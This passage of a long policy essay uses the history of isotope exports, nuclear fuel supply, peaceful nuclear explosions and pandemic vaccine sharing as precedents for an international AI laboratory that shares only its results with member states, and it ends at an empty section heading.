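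Foreign scientists could not buy American radioisotopes for the first year they were sold. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 banned the sharing of nuclear information and the export of material that could fuel a reactor or a bomb. It allowed the distribution of by-products such as isotopes, but the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) hesitated to send them overseas. Creager (2009), in *Radioisotopes as political instruments, 1946–1953*, reports that 96 foreign requests were waiting by mid-1947, 73 of them for medical research and treatment. An American working in Copenhagen wrote home that European biologists now thought the United States was about as secretive in science as the Soviet Union.

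In August 1947 the five AEC commissioners voted four to one to export isotopes. They wanted goodwill in Europe, and they expected American researchers to learn from what foreigners published. They also thought that exports might help the United States bargain for foreign uranium ore, and that the orders would give its spies useful information. One memorandum suggested that a well-known physicist who never ordered isotopes might be working on something more dangerous. Lewis Strauss, who voted against, thought that if the AEC would not ship to Russia it should not ship anywhere, because it could not control where the isotopes ended up.

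The export list covered 28 isotopes of 19 elements, and the State Department had to approve each country. Recipients promised to use the isotopes only for their stated purpose, to report their results every six months, and to let qualified scientists of all nations visit their laboratories. Creager points out that a country with nuclear ambitions was thereby agreeing to American intelligence-gathering.

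From the autumn of 1947 to the end of 1948, the AEC sent 356 shipments of isotopes abroad. Sweden received the most, 62, and England received 58. About 90% of the uses were in medicine or physiology. The hospitals and biologists who had asked for isotopes therefore mostly got them.

### The shipment to Norway

In April 1949 the AEC sent a small amount of radioactive iron to the Defence Research Establishment of Norway, a founding member of NATO, for research on steel that withstands high temperatures. Strauss noticed the shipment in the monthly list of exports he had asked for. Bourke Hickenlooper, a Republican senator, then told a congressional hearing that it broke the programme's rules, because such steel might go into jet engines and President Truman had announced the exports as being for medicine and biology. Truman had actually said they were "principally" for those uses. Hickenlooper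 also objected to sending isotopes to Finland, which had a pact with the Soviet Union, and to the French laboratory of the Joliot-Curies, whose left-wing politics were well known.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime bomb laboratory, answered that isotopes were about as useful for military atomic energy as a shovel. He was right that nobody could make a bomb from them. But Strauss and Hickenlooper worried about knowledge as well as material, and the AEC itself had noted in 1947 that working with isotopes would give foreign scientists experience that would help them develop atomic energy.

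Norway is a poor example of that danger, because withholding a little radioactive iron would not have delayed the reactor it was already planning at the same site. That reactor started up in 1951 with Norwegian heavy water and uranium that the Netherlands had bought before the war.

### Why isotopes did not replace reactors

Radioactive isotopes decay in transit. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so about 55% is left after a week's journey. Sodium-24, which doctors used to study blood circulation, loses half every 15 hours, so less than 4% is left after three days. A hospital far from Oak Ridge could hardly use it, while a country with its own reactor could make it the morning it was needed.

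Running a reactor also trains physicists and engineers, and it brings prestige. *Competing with the colonial scalpel*, a history of nuclear medicine in Taiwan, describes a government that promoted radioactive iodine as a sign of catching up with the West. It also saw American help as a chance to advance its reactor technology, which had potential military uses, and importing iodine would not have done that.

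Britain and Canada soon gave foreign buyers an alternative, exporting isotopes at similar prices with fewer restrictions than the United States. Within a year of starting, the British programme was exporting more than Oak Ridge. In 1951 the AEC relented and allowed foreign buyers to use isotopes in industry. Creager concludes that the AEC's controls had lost the United States political influence as well as sales. A sole AI laboratory would have no legal competitor, so it could keep strict conditions for longer.

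### Atoms for Peace and the Indian reactor

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace to the United Nations. Countries with nuclear programmes would give some of their material to a new international agency, which would pass it on for medicine, farming and electricity. *Negotiating Verification*, a history of nuclear inspections, stresses that the plan combined sharing with denial, because material in the common pool would no longer be available for weapons. The agency opened in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the large pool never came about. From 1954, a change in American law allowed the government to help other countries build reactors. Creager sees this partly as a response to the government's failure to dominate the isotope market.

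The new policy gave recipients much more of what they wanted, and much more nuclear capability. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes the irony that Iran's nuclear programme began with an Eisenhower-era agreement. The United States supplied the Tehran Research Reactor, which began operating in 1967 and originally ran on weapons-grade uranium.

Canada supplied India's large research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water. The reactor started in June 1960 and, according to *‘A heart within, a God overhead’*, a history of nuclear medicine in India, made the country one of the first in the developing world to produce isotopes on an industrial scale. Indian doctors no longer had to wait for foreign shipments, so the project succeeded as medical aid.

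But uranium in a working reactor gradually turns into plutonium, and this reactor could make enough for a bomb or two each year. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and neither supplier had insisted on international inspections. Indian engineers built a plant to separate the plutonium from the used fuel. In 1974 India used that plutonium to set off a nuclear explosion.

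### The explosions promised in Article V

American and Soviet engineers once hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours or to free natural gas trapped in rock. The same explosives could destroy a city, so a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons had to cover them too. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, every member except the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China promised never to make or acquire a nuclear explosive of any kind. Several governments, including Brazil's and India's, complained that they would lose a useful technology.

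Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty compensated states that gave up nuclear explosives by promising them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. A state that wanted to excavate a harbour, for example, could request an explosion through an international body or directly from a nuclear power. The nuclear power would bring its own device and set it off under international observation, charging as little as possible for the device and nothing for the research behind it. It would keep control of the device throughout, because the treaty also forbade nuclear powers to give anyone else control of one. This is probably the closest historical parallel to output-only sharing, because the recipient would get the excavation but learn very little about how to carry out another.

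The IAEA prepared for years to run the service. *Activities of the International Atomic Energy Agency Relevant to Article V* (1995) lists technical panels from 1970 to 1976, a special unit from January 1975, and an advisory group that drew up four possible forms for the legal agreements and last met in August 1977. In 1976 a team visited Egypt's Qattara Depression, a desert basin far below sea level, where planners wanted to generate electricity by letting in water from the Mediterranean. One scheme would have dug the channel with more than 200 nuclear explosions. In 1980 the agency published a glossary of the relevant terms in four languages, but neither Egypt nor anyone else ever requested an explosion.

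Peaceful nuclear explosions turned out not to be very useful, which was a bigger obstacle than distrust of the nuclear powers. American tests released natural gas, but it was too radioactive to sell, and explosions near the surface scattered radioactive soil. The United States ended its programme in 1977. The Soviet Union carried out more than a hundred such explosions and put out several burning gas wells this way, but it attracted no foreign customers. In 1985 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty noted that the benefits had still not been demonstrated. Since 1996 most countries have signed a treaty, not yet in force, that would ban nuclear explosions for any purpose.

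The nuclear powers therefore gave up almost nothing under Article V. States had better reasons to join the NPT, such as help with reactors and the hope that their neighbours would also renounce the bomb. An AI laboratory that promised members a cure for cancer might unintentionally be making an equally empty promise. A cautious government could ask for money in case the promised results never came.

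### India's "peaceful" test

India called its explosion of 18 May 1974 a peaceful nuclear explosion, but Raja Ramanna, who led the scientific team, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb. India had not broken the NPT, because it had refused to sign the treaty, which it considered unfair to countries without nuclear weapons. It maintained that it had also kept its promise to Canada about the reactor. Canada had warned India three years earlier that it would not accept this interpretation of the promise, and it ended nuclear cooperation with India after the explosion.

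India's description of its 1974 nuclear test as a peaceful explosion was plausible because the nuclear powers had spent years promoting such explosions, and the NPT had an article about them. A treaty like MAGIC might have the same problem with its exemption for narrow AI. A state could train a very capable general model and describe it as a tool for studying proteins. Inspectors would need a way to test what a model can do, because they could learn little from its declared purpose.

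The test also led Canada, the United States and several other suppliers to begin coordinating their nuclear exports and restricting technology that could produce bomb material. The Iranian newspaper Iran Daily quotes Bertrand Goldschmidt, a former chairman of the IAEA's board, as saying that the rules imposed no technical restrictions until the mid-1970s. The newspaper argues that Western governments have since eroded a right that persuaded countries to join the NPT.

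### Fuel in place of enrichment plants

Article IV recognises every member's "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits members to exchanging equipment, materials and information. It doesn't mention uranium enrichment, and governments still dispute whether the right covers it.

About seven of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. Most power reactors need fuel with 3–5% uranium-235, while a bomb needs about 90%. If a plant could remove the other atoms one by one, taking out 825 would leave seven in 175, or 4%, and taking out another 167 would leave seven in eight, or almost 90%. Real plants lose some uranium-235, but by the standard measure of enrichment work, reaching 4% still takes about three quarters of the work needed to reach 90%. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also enrich it the rest of the way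 to bomb material.

Suppliers would therefore rather sell fuel than centrifuges. Fuel in the right form carries fairly little risk. It reaches a power station as a solid sealed in metal, and a country would have to turn it back into gas before enriching it further. That takes time and is hard to hide from inspectors.

A country that buys reactor fuel needs to trust that the supply will continue. In 2009 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, called for an international reserve. *Low Enriched Uranium Bank Officially Operational in Kazakhstan* (The Diplomat, 2019) describes the reserve as a way to promote nuclear power without creating new routes to a bomb. It opened in October 2019 at a metals plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The IAEA, which owns the reserve, says it holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in the form of a gas compound, enough to make fuel that would power a large city for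 three years. IAEA members and other donors pledged $150 million to set it up and run it.

A state can buy from the IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank only if exceptional circumstances have cut off its supply and it can't get fuel in any other way. It must have accepted inspections of all its nuclear material, and the IAEA's board must not be considering any problem with those inspections. It does not have to give up enrichment. *The Astana Times* article "IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel" reports that no state has asked for any of the fuel.

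The bank is a reserve of last resort, so its disuse does not mean it has failed. But there is no sign that it has persuaded any government to give up enrichment. It is small, and the IAEA needed a transit agreement with Russia to move the fuel in and out, which might not reassure a government in a dispute with Moscow. The inspection rule also excludes Iran, whose enrichment worries other countries most, because Iran has been in dispute with the IAEA for years.

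### Who gave up enrichment and who refused

In a 2009 agreement with the United States, ten years before the nuclear fuel bank opened, the United Arab Emirates made a legally binding promise not to enrich uranium or separate plutonium on its territory. It had no enrichment industry to close, and the promise made it much easier to buy reactors and fuel. A South Korean company built four reactors at Barakah, which now produce about a quarter of the country's electricity. The UAE signed fuel contracts with suppliers in several countries so that no single supplier could easily shut the reactors down. It also obtained an assurance that the United States would not give any other state in the region better terms.

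Saudi Arabia has now obtained better terms from the United States by holding out. The two governments signed a nuclear agreement in July 2026 that supports Saudi plans to acquire enrichment technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*. In early December the agreement was about to take effect unless Congress blocked it. The Soufan Center's *Deal or No Deal* (2026) raises the question of whether other American partners will demand the same terms. The Emirates have an obvious claim to them.

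A state that accepted an AI laboratory's first offer would also risk a more stubborn neighbour getting more. It could ask for a clause like the Emirates', but that would only entitle it to reopen the deal and wouldn't undo the neighbour's gain.

The Saudi government's reasons have little to do with the price of fuel. The Carnegie Endowment mentions Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's repeated pledge to get a nuclear bomb if Iran does. The Stimson Center cites two other reasons, weaker American security guarantees and a wish for strategic autonomy, but doubts that the kingdom will rush to build a weapon.

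Buying enriched uranium would usually be cheaper than producing it. Enrichment is a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity, and a plant that serves a handful of reactors can't compete with the large plants in Europe, Russia and China. Brazil enriches some of its own uranium, partly because an American decision in 1974 put its future fuel supplies in doubt.

### The fear of a cut-off

Suppliers have cut off fuel often enough to make this a reasonable fear. In 1963, the United States agreed to supply India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. After India's nuclear test, Congress passed a law requiring customers to allow inspections of all their nuclear sites. India refused, and the United States stopped deliveries. India lost time and money, but its reactors kept running because another supplier, France, took over in 1982.

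In the 1970s Iran's government under the Shah lent about a billion dollars to Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company in France, and bought an indirect 10% share. Iran was to receive enriched uranium but no enrichment technology. After the 1979 revolution it never got any of the uranium. The United States also stopped supplying fuel for the research reactor in Tehran, and Iran eventually bought it from Argentina. When that fuel began to run out around 2010, Iran could not agree with other governments on how to replace it, and started enriching uranium to 20% itself.

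Iran then kept a large reserve of fuel. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Iran had 45.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20% in finished fuel for the reactor. The reactor uses five to seven kilograms a year, so this would last six and a half to nine years.

Fear of a cut-off explains only part of what Iran did. Iran had a secret weapons programme until 2003, and by June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a level no power station needs. Even so, American intelligence agencies judged in 2025 that it was not building a bomb. Iran most likely pursued enrichment because it offered both a secure supply of fuel and the option of building a weapon.

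In talks in February 2026, the American envoy Steve Witkoff offered Iran free fuel for its research reactors. The Iranians refused and, by Witkoff's account, called the offer "an assault on our dignity". Witkoff took the refusal as a sign that they only wanted to enrich. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association replies that Iran had always treated enrichment as a matter of sovereignty and had little reason to trust an American promise. The United States had left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018 while Iran was complying with it, and had bombed Iranian nuclear sites during negotiations in June 2025.

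Davenport has the better argument, because innocent states would often refuse free fuel too. Suppose an observer thinks a state is equally likely to want a weapons option or only to fear a fuel cut-off. If a state that wants the option would always refuse, and one that only fears a cut-off would refuse 80% of the time, a refusal should raise the observer's estimate that the state wants the option only from 50% to 56%. The motives of a government that turned down free AI results in place of its own programme would be just as hard to judge.

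### A shared enrichment plant for Iran

In 2025, negotiators had tried to reach a compromise in which several countries would jointly own an enrichment plant, share its fuel and monitor one another. Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025) credits the idea to Oman, though the New York Times had reported that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, proposed it. Axios' *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says* (2025) lists the United States, Iran, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Turkey as possible members.

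The United States and Iran could not agree on where to put the shared enrichment plant. According to The Boston Globe's *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment*, the United States ruled out a site in Iran, while Iran insisted on one. Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabian and Omani officials propose nuclear facilities for Iran* describes a compromise that would have put the plant on an island in the Gulf. An article in Responsible Statecraft suggested that Iran could make the centrifuges while somebody else ran them, which would have preserved Iran's skills and some of its pride. But Iran would join only if the shared plant was an addition to its own programme, Iran International reported. The United States wanted the plant to replace that programme.

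Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 and again on 28 February 2026, two days after talks in which Iran had offered to pause enrichment for several years. The two sides reached a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum in June. According to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), the memorandum required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and temporarily lifted some sanctions. It gave the two sides 60 days to settle the remaining issues, and they missed the deadline.

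Positions have hardened since. In May Iran had offered to send some of its highly enriched uranium abroad, according to Bloomberg's *Iran Makes New Offer on Uranium in Response to US, WSJ Says* (2026), and Kazakhstan was willing to take it. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that by November a senior Iranian official insisted none would leave the country. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) quotes Araghchi in early December as saying that diplomacy was still possible, but that the United States must first meet seven demands or take steps to build trust. Nobody has built a shared plant or agreed on a site for one.

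The Saudi agreement will make a compromise with Iran harder. It does not require Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol, a set of stricter rules that lets IAEA inspectors visit undeclared sites. The Arms Control Association's *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Makes Solving the Iranian Nuclear Challenge Much Harder* (2026) warns that this gives Iran, which has always refused to be singled out, a reason to reject those rules.

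### Fuel runs out, but published results do not

A reactor uses up its fuel, so a supplier can eventually shut it down by ending deliveries. Suppose a reactor produces electricity worth 100 a year and depends on one supplier. If the supplier stops, the state loses 100 a year once its fuel reserve runs out. Now suppose an AI laboratory publishes a batch of results each year, and each batch is worth 10 a year from then on. After ten years, the state gets 100 a year from results it already has. If the laboratory stops, the state keeps that 100 a year and misses only the batches that would have followed.

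A government that fears a cut-off should find a published database or proof much easier to accept than nuclear fuel. Forecasts and shipments of finished medicines are more like fuel, because the supplier can stop providing them.

The same permanence makes the bargain harder to enforce. A state that took the laboratory's results for ten years and then restarted its AI programme would lose only 10 in the first year and 20 in the second, because the laboratory couldn't take back the old results. Uranium, by contrast, can be shipped out of a country, as when Iran sent about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia under the 2015 agreement.

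Imported fuel fully replaces enrichment for a country that only wants electricity, because a reactor runs just as well on it as on fuel made at home. Iran and Saudi Arabia still wanted to enrich. Finished AI results are a much poorer replacement for an AI model, which can also answer new questions. A government that accepted only the results would give up civilian benefits as well as status and a military option, so more governments might refuse.

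States receiving AI results would also have only one supplier. For nuclear products, India could turn from the United States to France, and Swedish hospitals from Oak Ridge to Britain. A state that quarrelled with a sole AI laboratory could keep its old results but would have no lawful source of new ones from an equally powerful model.

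## Vaccine doses and the knowledge to make them

A country that imports vaccines depends on its suppliers, much like one that imports reactor fuel, but in a pandemic every other country wants the same product at once. For almost 20 years, poorer countries have argued with vaccine producers about how many doses they should get, how soon, and whether they should also get the technology to make their own.

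### Indonesia's refusal to share flu samples

Flu viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need fresh samples. For decades, countries sent samples to laboratories that worked with the World Health Organization (WHO). A WHO committee chose the strains for the next vaccine, and companies used them for free. According to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* (Garrett and Fidler, 2007), companies made 250–300 million doses a year, mostly for people in rich countries.

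Late in 2006 Indonesia stopped sending WHO samples of H5N1, a bird flu that was then infecting more people there than anywhere else. Fidler (2008) reports in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had given WHO. WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared samples without asking the countries that supplied them. The virologist Malik Peiris says in *One world, one health* that Indonesia could not afford the vaccine.

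Indonesia argued that the viruses were its property. It borrowed this idea from the Convention on Biological Diversity, which governments wrote partly to stop foreign companies from profiting freely from a country's plants and animals. The United States replied that withholding samples endangered everyone and would violate international health rules that were about to take effect. Fidler finds Indonesia's legal position plausible because no treaty then in force clearly required it to send samples. But he thinks the convention is poorly suited to a virus that governments want to eradicate.

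In March 2007 the United States and Japan offered $18 million to help six countries, including Indonesia, build vaccine factories and a stockpile. The offer averaged only $3 million per country and did not end the dispute. Indonesia resumed sending some samples in September, but WHO's members did not agree on new rules until 2011.

### What companies and states promised in 2011

Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, states agree to send samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic to WHO's laboratory network. To get the samples, a company outside the network must sign a binding contract with WHO. According to *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty*, vaccine makers typically promise to donate at least 10% of their vaccine as they produce it during a pandemic, or to reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices. They can also license their technology to manufacturers in developing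 countries, but the framework does not require it. Companies that use the network pay WHO an annual contribution.

The promise of doses is untested because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009. During that pandemic, WHO sent 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, mostly after the worst had passed.

The framework requires companies to sign an agreement before they receive certain material, but *Navigating the policy landscape* points out that the definition of this material does not include genetic sequences. A company that can build a vaccine from a sequence in a public database may never need a physical sample, and so may never have to promise WHO any doses.

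### COVAX

COVAX was an international scheme to buy COVID-19 vaccines and share them fairly. WHO launched it in April 2020 with partners including Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. Gavi describes a plan to provide up to 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. About 950 million would go free to lower-income countries, up to 950 million to countries that paid for their own, and another 100 million to refugees and others whom no government would vaccinate.

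| Date | Doses planned | Doses delivered |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 640 million | 105 million |
| End of 2021 | 2 billion | Almost 1 billion |
| End of 2023 | No comparable target | Almost 2 billion |

The June figures come from Verdict, a business publication. The later ones come from *Lessons from COVAX* (2026) by Itad, a consultancy that evaluated COVAX. Low- and middle-income countries received 833 million doses in 2021, not far below the 950 million planned for the poorer ones. But about nine tenths of all COVAX doses that year arrived in the second half, when many rich countries had already vaccinated most of their adults.

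By the time low-income countries first got vaccines, 88% of high-income countries had started vaccinating, along with 60% of upper-middle-income and 30% of lower-middle-income ones, according to Gavi's *Evaluation COVAX Facility AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts*. In mid-2021, less than 2% of Africans had received a dose. At the end of 2023, still only 36.1% of people in low-income countries had received one.

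Rich countries ordered vaccines early, and COVAX could not raise cash quickly enough in 2020 to compete with them. It then relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, and India halted vaccine exports in the spring of 2021 when its own cases surged. By 2022 COVAX had more doses than countries could use. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) describes doses close to their expiry dates, refrigeration shortages and falling public demand. Money to help countries distribute the vaccines was not ready when the first doses arrived.

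COVAX still supplied 74% of the doses that low-income countries received, and without it many people there would presumably have waited longer or gone without. But a health minister who had planned around the forecast for June 2021 would have had reason not to rely on the next one.

### Patents and know-how

In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to let countries set aside patents and other intellectual property on COVID-19 products until the pandemic was over. The United States supported this for vaccines the following May, while the European Union, Britain and Switzerland resisted. In June 2022 the WTO agreed on a narrower measure that, for five years, let developing countries authorise their companies to make and export patented COVID-19 vaccines without the owners' consent. By then vaccines were in surplus, and no country appears to have used the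 measure.

Drug companies argued that patents were not what limited supply. Moderna had promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, and nobody brought a copy of its vaccine to market. A patent describes an invention, but a factory also needs the suppliers, machine settings and quality tests that make each batch come out right. The companies were probably correct that a patent waiver alone would have added few doses quickly. That strengthens the case for sharing know-how, but the makers of the leading mRNA vaccines mostly declined to share theirs with manufacturers in poorer countries.

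The British-Swedish company AstraZeneca shared its know-how with the Serum Institute of India, which made more than a billion doses. This shows that an experienced manufacturer can learn to make a new vaccine within months. But when India banned exports, other developing countries saw that a factory in one of them might not help the rest.

### The mRNA programme in South Africa

An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that make a person's cells produce a harmless piece of a virus, which trains the immune system to recognise the virus. In June 2021 WHO and the Medicines Patent Pool, which negotiates drug licences for poorer countries, set up a programme to spread this technology. They based it at Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town. Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech did not share their methods, so Afrigen and South African university scientists copied Moderna's vaccine from public information.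 By early 2022 they had made it in laboratory quantities.

Afrigen then began training staff from about 15 manufacturers in countries such as Argentina, Indonesia and Senegal. Demand for COVID-19 vaccines was already falling, so the partners turned to other diseases. An Argentine company led development of an mRNA vaccine against H5N1. By late 2026 the programme had given these manufacturers training and equipment, but no vaccine from it seems to have reached the market.

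Copying the design took months, but more than five years after the programme began, its members were still working towards a product they could sell. The groups that rebuilt AlphaFold 3 from its published description had an easier task, because they needed no factory or clinical trials.

Vaccine doses give the countries that receive them almost no dangerous capability, but factories are riskier. In 1990 Iraq took over a plant built to make vaccine against foot-and-mouth disease and used it to produce botulinum toxin for weapons. An mRNA factory is less worrying because it doesn't need to grow dangerous microbes. The companies that made mRNA vaccines kept their methods to themselves mainly for commercial reasons, and governments that remember this may suspect an AI laboratory of the same motive.

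### The Pandemic Agreement of 2025

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Article 12 ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025) sets a target for participating manufacturers to give WHO rapid access, in a pandemic, to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they make against the disease. They would donate at least 10% of production and reserve the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices. WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need. *Implementation of the WHO Pandemic Agreement* calculates that if companies made 10 billion vaccine doses, WHO would get about 2 billion, enough for a billion people at two doses each.

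The share applies to production in real time, which is meant to prevent another long wait. Suppose factories make 1 billion doses a month and rich countries have already ordered 4 billion. If the factories filled those orders first, poorer countries would get nothing for four months. If WHO received 20% of each month's production, poorer countries would have 800 million doses by then, and the rich countries would wait five months for their full order instead of four.

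Companies can decide whether to take part, even those based in countries outside WHO, according to The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper. The United States, one of the largest vaccine producers, left WHO in January 2026. The agreement also doesn't forbid export bans, and says only that emergency trade measures should be "targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary". India could have described its 2021 ban in those words.

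The World Health Assembly's *WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2025) asks governments to promote technology transfers "as mutually agreed", including to WHO's training centres. A footnote defines this phrase as "willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms". A company can therefore refuse to share its technology, as Moderna did with Afrigen.

| | Developing countries asked for | Producing countries asked for | The agreement |
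|---|---|---|---|
| Doses | A fixed share, guaranteed by contracts that users of pathogens must sign | Flexible terms that don't burden early research | A 20% target for companies that take part |
| Technology | Stronger obligations to share know-how and licences | Voluntary transfers only | Voluntary transfers, with licences as an option in contracts |

### The unfinished annex

The 20% target does not yet bind any country, because the Pandemic Agreement is not in force. Governments cannot sign it until member states adopt an annex on how countries will share pathogens and the benefits that come from them. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025).

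In December 2025 more than 80 states, mostly developing countries, submitted draft contracts that would make access to pathogens conditional on enforceable benefits. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that the European Union and other industrialised countries objected to imposing full obligations from the earliest stages of research because they feared this would slow research, burden small companies and encourage people to get their samples elsewhere. In February 2026 South Centre, a think tank founded by developing countries, complained in its *SC Statement to IGWG5 on WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) that the latest draft required governments to share pathogens quickly but left the sharing of benefits "entirely voluntary".

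The negotiators missed their deadline of May 2026 and gave themselves another year. In July they compared two proposals. Under the African countries' proposal, countries that supply samples and raw data would keep control of them and let others use them through a WHO network, much as an AI laboratory would keep its model and share access to it on its own terms. The European proposal would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules.

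The talks have not yet produced a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reported on 13 November that members still aimed to finish by May 2027. Even if they do, they will still have to settle what the 20% means in practice. *Beyond frictionless access* argues that auditors need a way to measure real-time production, and that an affordable price should take account of production costs, public subsidies and the buyer's income.

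### Whether reliable doses would have been enough

Developing countries may have wanted the technology to make vaccines because the doses came late, or they may have wanted it anyway. If late doses were the reason, an AI laboratory could satisfy many governments by reliably delivering its AI's results. If not, those governments would still ask for the model itself, even if delivery were perfect.

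Childhood vaccines provide some evidence that reliable supply matters. Fidler notes that WHO, Gavi and UNICEF had improved poorer countries' access to them, while arrangements for flu vaccines, the subject of the 2007 dispute, were much weaker. African governments had imported nearly all their vaccines for decades. In April 2021, during the worst of the shortage, the African Union set a goal of making 60% of them in Africa by 2040. *Africa's Critical Role in Shaping and Implementing the Pandemic Agreement's PABS Annex* adds that African laboratories were among the first to sequence the COVID-19 virus and share the results, yet their countries still waited for vaccines. Precious Matsoso, who co-chaired the treaty negotiations, says in *Pandemic treaty must secure rights for poorest* that going back to "the same handful of countries" for vaccines isn't resilience.

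But India and South Africa asked for the patent waiver two months before Britain began its vaccination campaign, so they were not reacting to late COVAX deliveries. They may have expected delays, since rich countries had already reserved much of the supply. The demand for technology also outlasted the shortage. The Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) reports that on the last day, negotiators were still arguing about technology transfer after agreeing on every other article and on a share of production for WHO.

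That last dispute is weaker evidence than it looks, because the share of production was only a promise, and governments that had seen COVAX miss its targets had good reason to want a factory in case the promise failed. South Africa's health minister, Aaron Motsoaledi, speaking for the African region, called the 20% a "positive first step" (Health Policy Watch, *Country after country endorses pandemic agreement in enormous show of support*).

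Both explanations are probably right, but for different countries. India, Brazil and Indonesia had vaccine industries before COVID-19 and would have wanted new technology for the jobs and exports even if doses had arrived on time. Most low-income countries had no such industry, and their governments might well have accepted doses alone if deliveries had been on time. After 2021, a supplier would have to keep its promises for years before those governments trusted it. The surplus of 2022 did little to restore trust because it came when fewer people wanted the vaccine.

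### Scarce doses and copied results

Rich countries got vaccines first because a dose that went to Ghana could not also go to Germany, and governments put their own voters first. The main cause of COVAX's failure does not apply to proofs and databases, because they can be copied for every member at once.

Members could still have to wait for the results they commission, because the laboratory has limited computers and staff. If 150 members each made ten requests a year and the laboratory could complete 500, two thirds would have to wait. In an emergency, the host country would be tempted to serve itself first, as India did with its vaccines.

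Supply is also limited when the laboratory's designs have to be manufactured. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days. Sending that design to every government would have cost almost nothing, but most governments would still have had to wait for someone else to make the doses.

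## What states ask for besides finished results

Governments would want more from advanced AI than finished results, even if every result arrived on time. Governments and analysts mostly mention economic growth, the ability to develop AI themselves, security, and a say in decisions about AI. An international laboratory that shared only outputs could help with growth and some kinds of security, but it would have to offer something else to governments that wanted their own AI or a say in decisions.

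### What governments and analysts say they want

In February, governments at the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi endorsed a declaration on making AI resources cheaper and easier to get, so that all countries can "develop, adopt and deploy AI". The list published with the declaration has 87 countries, the European Union and a United Nations fund for rural development. Vikaspedia, an Indian government website, gives a later total of 91. The United States, China, Russia and Iran all endorsed the declaration, and its voluntary initiatives made that easier. Even under a treaty like MAGIC, a country could develop AI in the declaration's sense by training small models for its own languages.

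The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, met in New Delhi in September. Zhang (2026), in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, reports that they see "immense opportunities" in AI for growth and sustainable development. They also asked for developing countries to have more say in global decisions generally, not specifically on AI. Dennis and colleagues cite a United Nations count of seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. Only the G7 countries had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none.

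Dennis and colleagues call the wish to develop AI at home "technological self-determination", meaning a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit its own values and needs, without undue foreign control. They warn that benefit-sharing can weaken this capacity if it comes with restrictions on developing competing models. A treaty that created a sole laboratory would impose that restriction.

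In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) are more critical. They think "sharing" may just be another form of dependency, and that past efforts in health and space rarely made power more equal. By their account, developing countries want sovereignty and control over AI, while fairness has very little influence on rich countries' decisions. They raise as a research question whether India, as a huge market for AI companies, could demand both access to leading models and the means to develop its own.

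| What states want | What outputs could provide | What outputs would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Better medicines, crops and materials | Everyday office and software work, which needs a running model |
| Their own AI | Some training data | A leading model and the experience of building one |
| Security | Warnings of epidemics, repairs for weak encryption | Private answers for defence ministries |
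| A say in decisions | Nothing | Votes on what the laboratory builds and releases |

The gap in the first row could be large. Dennis and colleagues note that AI has so far raised productivity most in work that relies on software. They also warn that poorer countries could lose their advantage in labour-intensive industries if AI replaces workers. A new malaria drug would help the Philippines, but it wouldn't help a call centre in Manila compete with AI. The call centre could still use any models the treaty permitted.

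Outputs can meet a security need that countries have in common. The United States shares its tracking data on objects in orbit with other governments, including China's, so that satellites don't collide. This works even between rivals because a collision harms everyone who uses space.

### The cut-off of June 2026

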